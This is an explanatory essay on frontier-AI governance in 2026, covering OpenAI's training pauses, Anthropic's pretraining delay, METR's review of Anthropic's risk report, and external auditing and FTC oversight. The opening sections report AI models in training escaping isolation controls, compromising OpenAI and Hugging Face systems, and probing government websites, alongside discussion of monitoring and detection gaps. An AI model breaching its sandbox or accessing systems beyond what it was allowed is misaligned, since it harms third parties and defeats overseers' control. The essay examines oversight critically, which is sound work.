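| Announced on 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on new models meant for release; the largest planned run stayed on hold | The July incident, and signs that the coming Astra model might be dangerous |
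| September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet |

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in a July cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, so a review just before launch would come too late.

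According to OpenAI's November account, the third interruption ran from 20 September to 1 October, but for most of the models it may have lasted about six days instead of eleven. In September, the company reported that it had stopped the affected run and only "subsequently" decided to pause the others. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts that decision hours after OpenAI disclosed some other incidents on Friday 25 September.

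It is hard to judge how much these interruptions achieved. OpenAI spent part of the summer strengthening its research environments and attacking them to find weaknesses, but a model still found a gap in September. Detection seems to have improved. In July, OpenAI began treating the breakout as a security incident only the day after an internal service had failed, while in September the alert took 15 minutes. But two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and nobody can count the ones that monitoring missed, since OpenAI didn't monitor every training run that used tools until August.

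The safeguards require a lot of computing power and extra training, which is some evidence that OpenAI takes them seriously. In August, it estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. After the September incident, it decided not to resume training the model involved and to start a new run with more work on getting the model to behave as intended.

OpenAI told reporters that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the judgement to the company that wanted to continue. It added blocks in two independent layers and restarted on 1 October.

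### Anthropic's delay and METR's doubts

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, at first argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. The company made that argument in August, pointing to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 20 October. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues something its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was true, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently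 ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for a low risk matters as much as the estimate. If a bank has had no fraud because its new clerk doesn't yet understand the accounts, it can't expect that to last. Similarly, a finding of low risk that rests on a model's limited capability may stop being true with the next model, and a laboratory that can't detect the change could keep citing the old result.

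METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There may be good security reasons to withhold such examples, but anyone who relied on the published report would have been too optimistic.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's interruptions followed breaches.

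Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees this experiment as a small step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Two weeks could be enough to find a serious fault, but only if the tests can detect it, and METR doubted that they could.

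The six-week delay may slow progress less than it seems, because smaller-scale research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the steps but thinks that getting to a very low risk would require a slowdown of many years and an international agreement. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can set one company back a lot without changing much for everyone else.

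### Who checks the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic now let outside experts work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators in November, and set out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with such evaluators, after committing to give them access like an employee's.

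METR's review is a good argument for this kind of access, because the unpublished material changed METR's opinion. Outsiders can also notice things that a company hasn't confirmed, as when Transluce reported in September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. But embedded experts have no legal power to stop a training run, and they may hesitate to publish harsh findings if they want the company to invite them back.

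The White House has asked for more formal checks through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

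The auditors could arrive a month before the standards they need. Without a standard, an auditor can check whether OpenAI follows its own 30-minute rule but has no agreed basis for deciding whether 30 minutes is too long. The companies will also choose the auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but they work under laws and professional rules that took decades to develop.

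The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can compel companies to provide evidence. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

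The inquiry is about unfair or deceptive practices, so the FTC could compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew. It might also be interested in a broken promise under the accord. But the FTC doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and it mostly acts after the fact. This approach could also encourage companies to promise less about safety, since they would then have fewer promises to break.

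The public mostly sees what the companies choose to disclose. Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI has disclosed some embarrassing cases this way. But TechSpot reports that the Australian authorities learned only in September that an agent had got around restrictions on a government statistics site in June. OpenAI may have discovered the case late or reported it slowly, and outsiders can't tell which. The EU's AI Act will at least set deadlines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems.

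### Who should decide when a laboratory can continue

The best argument for leaving these decisions to the companies is that they can act quickly. OpenAI softened GPT-4o's behaviour on a Sunday night, within hours of recognising the problem, and no regulator could have ordered that so fast. OpenAI's engineers also know its systems best. Fixed legal tests might not have helped in April 2025 either, because the update passed the tests that existed. A company that fears punishment may also be slower to admit mistakes.

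Competition is the main argument against pausing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists promises to halt development among the features of these companies' policies, but a company that keeps such a promise may fall behind a rival that doesn't. OpenAI makes this point itself in a proposal of 30 November, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company wants all developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed levels of capability, starting with how well people can monitor a model. It hasn't specified the first level or what would count as proof. An agreement would also have to settle who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

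Companies may not be able to agree among themselves to slow down. TechSpot reports that the two chief executives' calls to do so helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, since competitors who agree to produce less can break competition law. A legal requirement to pause would avoid that problem. Amodei wants a federal law that covers risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development, with states free to go further in most areas. Some rules already exist, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

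An independent authority could fail too. It would need experts who can earn far more at the laboratories, and the government overseeing it might not want it to act. In September, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". An authority under such a government might approve everything, making risky models look safe.

The answer could differ for stopping and restarting. Stopping has to be fast, and a mistaken stop usually wastes only time and money, so a laboratory should let many people order one, including a tester who can't yet explain what feels wrong. Restarting is rarely as urgent, and by then the company has a strong financial reason to believe it has solved the problem. OpenAI's most capable models were idle for at least several days in September. An outside body could have used those days to examine the repairs, test the shutdown and read the new safety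 case before OpenAI resumed training.
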